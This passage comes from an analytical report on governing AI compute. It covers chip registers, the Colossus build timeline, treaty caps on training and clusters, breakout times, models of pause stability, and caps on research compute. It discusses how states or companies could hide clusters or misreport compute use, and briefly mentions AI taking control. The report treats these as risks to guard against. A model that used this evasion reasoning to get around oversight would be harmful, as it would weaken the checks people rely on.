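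Commercial secrecy is a more serious concern. A list of orders would show competitors who was about to expand, and thieves or foreign spies where the most valuable chips were going. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can compromise sensitive information and concentrate power, and they suggest limiting it to large-scale compute. A regulator could keep the list confidential and wouldn't need to know anything about a company's models or data, but the list could still leak. A register is justified only if the value of its warning outweighs that risk, which seems plausible for clusters of 100,000 chips and much less so for clusters of a few hundred.

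Some companies already disclose part of this information. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year. Journalists have also reported large orders by Google and others. A company that depends on secrecy would have a stronger case against publishing this information than against reporting it confidentially.

Any list goes out of date when chips are resold or orders are redirected, as when Nvidia sent xAI chips it had reserved for Tesla. Honest companies would report such changes if required to, but to catch the others, officials would have to compare sales records with what owners say they have, and sometimes count the chips. Missing servers should be hard to explain if they held 100,000 chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that stealing or diverting enough chips becomes easier as the number needed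 for a dangerous model falls.

A national register also can't cover chips that another country makes and keeps. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by theoretical speed, so American sales records cover a shrinking share of Chinese compute. China would have to keep its own register, and the United States would need a way to check it. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. Only two include identity checks by compute providers. Those checks would matter when the chips' owner and user are in different countries.

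A new register would also have to cover the tens of millions of H100-equivalents already sold. Owners could declare these once, as they would under most of the proposed agreements, but some might leave chips out. These older chips would fairly quickly become a smaller share of the world's compute as the stock grew. If the stock grew 2.5-fold in the register's first year, chips sold after the register opened would provide about 60% of the compute at the end of that year.

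### A register that would have caught Colossus

Whether a register would give useful warning depends mostly on what triggers a report. The table applies four register designs to Colossus, counting from 22 July 2024, when Musk said training had begun. The first row assumes that xAI had ordered at least some of its chips by the end of March, when it already had a site and a target date.

| What triggers the report | First date on which Colossus would appear | Compared with the start of training |
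|---|---|---|
| An order with a chosen site, reported within a week | 7 April 2024 at the latest | At least 106 days before |
| Delivery of the first rack, reported within a week | 10 July 2024 | 12 days before |
| A count of installed chips each quarter | 30 September 2024 | 70 days after |
| A yearly report on the EU's schedule | 15 May 2025 | 297 days after |

A quarterly count of installed chips would have missed the start of xAI's installation by only a few days. The first rack would have arrived around 3 July, just after the count on 30 June, and by the next count the full cluster had been online for four weeks. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that started on the full cluster on 2 September would by then have been about a day from finishing. A register updated every quarter is too slow for a builder like xAI unless it covers orders as well as installed chips.

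A reporting duty should therefore start when a company orders chips or agrees to take over someone else's, and the company should have to add the site as soon as it chooses one. The report should state the number and type of chips, the planned delivery dates and the operator. Any change of site or recipient should require a new report before the chips move. This rule would have produced a separate warning when the Tesla order was redirected.

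The register should record the operator as well as the legal owner. Colossus 2 belongs jointly to xAI and outside investors, and Epoch AI lists it under xAI only for simplicity. A buyer can split legal ownership among several companies that each stay below the threshold, so the count would have to include affiliates and add up orders over a period such as a year. Otherwise a buyer could place twenty orders of 5,000 chips each and never file a report.

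A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would make sense because satellite detection becomes unreliable below about that size. Colossus would also have crossed it at a tenth of its first full size.

Sellers should report as well as buyers. If Nvidia reported selling 100,000 chips to a company that had declared 60,000, an official could ask the company about the other 40,000 and would know which building to visit. This check requires serial numbers that follow the chips from the chip designer through the server maker to the operator. It doesn't depend on estimates of the world's compute, which may be off by several times the size of Colossus.

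Large leases would need a separate report, due before the tenant starts work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so by that method nothing changed when Anthropic took over Colossus 1. An ordinary ownership register would also miss the change. A report filed when the lease was signed could have given a regulator up to about four weeks' notice, and perhaps more if the two companies signed before the announcement.

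Somebody would also have to read the reports and be able to tell an unusual order from a routine one. They could infer little about when Microsoft's next large training run will start from an order for another 100,000 chips, but the same order from a company founded the year before, for delivery to a disused factory, would justify a phone call that day.

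## Could a cap on compute hold if clusters can be built in months?

A cap on compute is a legal limit on how many chips a company or country may have, or on how large a training run may be. Without such a limit, an official who learns of a worrying chip order can ask questions about it but cannot refuse it. Fast construction does little to weaken a cap that controls the supply of chips. A cap that depends on chips staying in storage or buildings staying empty is much more vulnerable, because a party that already has the chips could have them working within months.

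### Caps on imports, buildings and training

The United States came close to capping the compute of most other countries. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy as many American AI chips as they wanted, while rivals such as China would generally be refused. Nearly every other country got a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. American export rules count an H100 as 15,824 of these units, so the quota was worth about 50,000 H100s per country, half as many as the first Colossus had, though companies with special approval could exceed it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced it was rescinding the rule.

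A quota like this works however fast the buyer builds, because the seller needs permission before shipping the chips. But this one covered only exports, so xAI could have filled Colossus without counting against any quota.

Halts on data-centre building are weak caps on compute because they restrict sites rather than chips, so a developer can take the same chips to another county. Some American cities and counties have temporarily stopped approving data centres, mostly in response to local worries such as electricity and water. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year halt in August 2025, and legislators in several states have since proposed statewide halts. A halt that covered only new buildings would also have missed Colossus, which went into an existing factory.

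Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI.

Treaty proposals combine limits on training with limits on chips. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster larger than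 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten collect the limits from this draft and three other 2025 proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. In the table, the H100 figures for the last two proposals are conversions at 16-bit speed.

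| Proposal | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above | Ban on clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
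| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) |

The lowest and highest proposed limits on training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 would pass the lowest in half an hour and the highest in about 20 days. Miotti and colleagues' proposal would have banned the first Colossus, which had ten times the computing power their limit for clusters allowed. Aguirre's limit for clusters is the same number as in President Biden's order, so whether it covered Colossus would again depend on the number format.

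MIRI's limit is so low partly to allow for better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, so their draft also bans research into more capable general AI. They say such a ban is normally a bad idea but necessary here.

### How long a breakout takes

Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. The same problem arises with any cap. A party that decides to leave an agreement, or to cheat on it, needs some time to reach the forbidden capability:

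breakout time = time to get the chips + time to house and power them + time to train

The cap holds only if the other parties can notice a violation and respond in less time than it takes to build a cluster. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so the table uses a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest threshold among the proposed bans, as a stand-in. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, and excludes research and failed runs.

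| State of the chips | Time until they work | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,475,000 H100-equivalents already running, as at Colossus 2 | none | 20 days | 20 days |
| 278,000 in storage, housed as fast as the first part of Colossus 2 | 233 days | 105 days | 11 months |
| 278,000 in storage, housed in 24 months | 730 days | 105 days | 27 months |
| Neither chips nor chip factories | a decade or more | 105 days | a decade or more |

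Fast construction matters most when the chips exist but there is no data center to run them in. Suppose inspectors notice missing chips after 90 days, when the next update of MIRI's proposed register is due, and governments take another six months to act. If the builder needed 24 months, governments would have well over a year to spare. With a builder as fast as xAI, they would have about two months, or would be nearly four weeks too late if the dangerous run took only 10²⁶ FLOP.

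A smaller cluster would not necessarily be quicker. A party that copied the first Colossus could have 100,000 chips working more than three months sooner than it could have 278,000, but training would then take almost ten months, and the whole attempt about 14 months.

If the chips must first be made, constructing the data centre accounts for little of the delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if today's chips and their supply chain no longer existed. The country could build the data centre while it was still working on the chip factories, so finishing the data centre 20 months sooner might save no time overall. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the time from starting a project to deploying its product also lengthens as the required compute grows.

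That long delay depends on the factories being gone. About 13 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide in 2025, or 278,000 every eight days. Once the factories were turning out chips, a party that kept a tenth of that output could collect 278,000 in about eleven weeks. Housing them would then be the slowest step again for most builders. This is why MIRI's draft would let the coalition limit annual chip production, leaving enough to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth. It also tightly restricts sales of the machines that make chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would not need to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does under nuclear rules.

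However, MIRI's draft lets existing chips keep running old models under inspection, to preserve the benefits of current AI and make the agreement politically easier. A government that openly withdrew could then start training on working clusters without building anything, as in the first row of the table. Scher and colleagues accept that this could leave little time to intervene. They rely on close monitoring, a willingness to enforce the rules, and the fact that a few large known sites are easier to disable than many scattered ones. Their enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, which would be too slow to stop a 20-day training run, though the threat of them might deter one.

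### Why the time to respond shrinks

A pause can also become more fragile while everybody obeys it, if only training stops and the supply of chips keeps growing. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than six months. In the simplest version of the model:

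catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ

Here G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan chooses the values so that catching up takes 12 months at the start of a pause.

Both countries then stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that secretly resumed research would have more compute to use. It could catch up in 8.6 months after a one-year pause, and in 5.7 months after a two-year pause. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

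Gan also asks how long both countries would keep paying for inspections. In the worked example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from the pause, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from cheating successfully. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. A 32% chance of detection is just enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must find violations faster to keep that chance at 32%, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds what either country gains from the pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, this would happen after 10.9 months.

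Gan chose the payoffs and costs rather than estimating them, so the exact dates mean little. A 32% chance of detection leaves a 68% chance that an attempt succeeds, which is hardly reassuring if one success could be catastrophic. But the direction of the result depends much less on the chosen payoffs and costs, since catch-up time in this model falls whenever compute grows during the pause.

This is a good argument for capping chips as well as training. Fast construction means new chips spend less time waiting for a building, so compute grows faster and the response time shortens sooner. Halting new data centres would help less than limiting chip production, since chips could pile up in warehouses and a fast builder could house them later. The problem is also worse between countries with similar amounts of compute. In Gan's example, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still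 six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months from the start.

### Could a secret project defeat a cap?

The most common objection to a treaty is that a country could sign it and carry on in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could rule out deliberately concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Even without concealment, a site with 10,000 is around the limit of what satellites reliably find. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

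MIRI replies that a secret project needs more than a hidden building. Under the draft, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. Governments could demand inspections at short notice and would also use their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research, so inspectors could interview many of them. A cheating government would have to hide the chips, the researchers and any new training methods.

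This reply is fairly strong for a site of 10,000 chips, because Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expect danger. A run slightly above it would break the treaty without necessarily producing a dangerous model. The reply is weaker for 100,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The reply also assumes that the ban on research works. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bringing chips into declared sites may not give enough assurance if a government deliberately undermines the process in its own country.

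A secret project would probably take longer than the four months xAI needed to build Colossus. xAI got its chips running early by putting generators and temporary cooling equipment outside the building, where outsiders counted them. Fast construction helps a government more once it no longer minds being seen.

Fast construction could also help governments that want to comply. MIRI's draft gives them 120 days to find their clusters and gather them into declared facilities, almost exactly as long as xAI took to fill the Memphis factory. Scher and colleagues expect that some countries would need extra data-centre space for this. As an alternative, they suggest declaring sites in stages, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They worry that stages would give governments more chances to hide chips. If a government can build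 quickly, though, stages seem safer for the largest stocks of chips, because inspectors would reach those before anyone could move them to a new site.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford, and the RAND-linked report by Baker and colleagues focus on how to check an agreement and leave the limits to the negotiators. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, both include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, chip registers, satellites and whistleblower protection. Neither includes a cap on chip production, which only Scher and colleagues and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Inspections can show that a party is cheating, but how long the others then have to act depends largely on how many chips that party can get.

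Nuclear agreements offer some precedent for both parts. Gan cites an American assessment of the START treaty, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment separated collecting information from judging whether a violation mattered and from having countermeasures ready in time. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at designated sites. Inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles big enough to carry a missile as they left a factory. Scher and colleagues add that AI chips are harder to monitor because it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip can do.

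### Does fast construction make a pause cheaper?

Fast construction also makes a pause easier to undo, which might make governments more willing to try one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later from a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed of development. That worry is more serious if recovery takes years. A country that stopped building data centres for a year could have 100,000 chips working in a converted factory about four months after resuming, provided it still had the chips, the money and a contractor as fast as xAI's.

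Chip supply might not recover quickly after a pause. A factory that has lost its customers may close or switch to other products, and the production limits in MIRI's draft would deliberately keep a country from restoring capacity quickly. A pause is therefore easier to reverse if it stores the chips than if it stops their manufacture. But a country could also put stored chips back to use quickly, so storing them does less to prevent a breakout.

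A quick restart can also make an agreement more stable, because it lets the honest party respond sooner. In Gan's example, each side deters the other by threatening to resume development. The agreement lasts 18.9 months if resuming involves no delay, 14.8 months if it takes one month, and 10.9 months if it takes two. But fast construction also helps a cheater advance, and which effect is larger depends on who has more chips waiting and who learns of the breach first.

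How much the United States would lose by slowing down also depends on how its lead is measured. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the American advantage over China comes more from having about nine times as much AI compute than from being a few months ahead in research. A country can slow its research for a while without giving up its chips. But the advantage could shrink if export controls failed, an objection Parrack considers. Chinese builders could then put the extra chips to work quickly.

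Restarting quickly is also risky. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) warns of a "software overhang" if a pause stops only training runs. Researchers would keep finding better methods, and progress could come in a sudden burst once training resumed. Other countries could steal the unused methods before then.

A pause is easiest to reverse if the clusters keep running. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests, as a first option, that companies temporarily use all their compute to answer customers' requests with existing models. They would keep earning money, and ending the pause would require no construction. The main weaknesses are that companies could generate training data for later use and that people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

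### Limiting how compute is used

A milder version of that idea would let companies build as much as they like but limit the share of compute they spend on making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026) set out such a plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which they published in November. It has four steps:

1. A company logs every job on its chips, with details such as the user, the type of chip and the hours it took.
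2. It converts the hours into a common unit and labels each job according to whether it helps to improve AI capabilities.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects it labelled as something else.
4. An independent auditor checks the figures.

The company would then shift compute away from capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The rest is idle or goes to safety research and checks for misuse.

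In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

There is some evidence that such a cap would slow research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to growth in its research compute. In the paper's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so cutting research compute from 66% to 15% of the total would roughly halve the speed of progress if labour stayed the same. The real effect might be larger, because AI systems now do part of the labour and also need compute.

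Fast construction would weaken the cap, because a fixed share of a growing total also grows. If a company's compute tripled every year, as the world's stock did in 2025, 15% of it would equal 66% of the original total after about 16 months. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would avoid this, but companies would presumably resist it more strongly. AI Futures Project also objects that under any constant share, most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have the extra time later, when the risks are higher and AI could help more with safety research.

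A cap would also be difficult to audit. Dean and Larsen think that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%. For a company with as much compute as Colossus 2, 6% would be nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. An audit could therefore slow a company's research overall without ruling out a particular run.

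Someone also has to decide what counts as improving capabilities. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves room for safety research and serving customers but counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. Another option is to restrict which models may help with research, for example to those that are several months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps about as good as such delays or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research at once, and the delay would have more effect later.

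All these limits require auditors to know about every cluster a company uses. Lifland points out that a company could otherwise report its known chips accurately and do the forbidden work elsewhere. Even at xAI's pace, an honest company that reported every two weeks would usually have to mention a new cluster before or soon after it began training there. Auditors would need the sellers' and landlords' records to find a cluster that a company left out.
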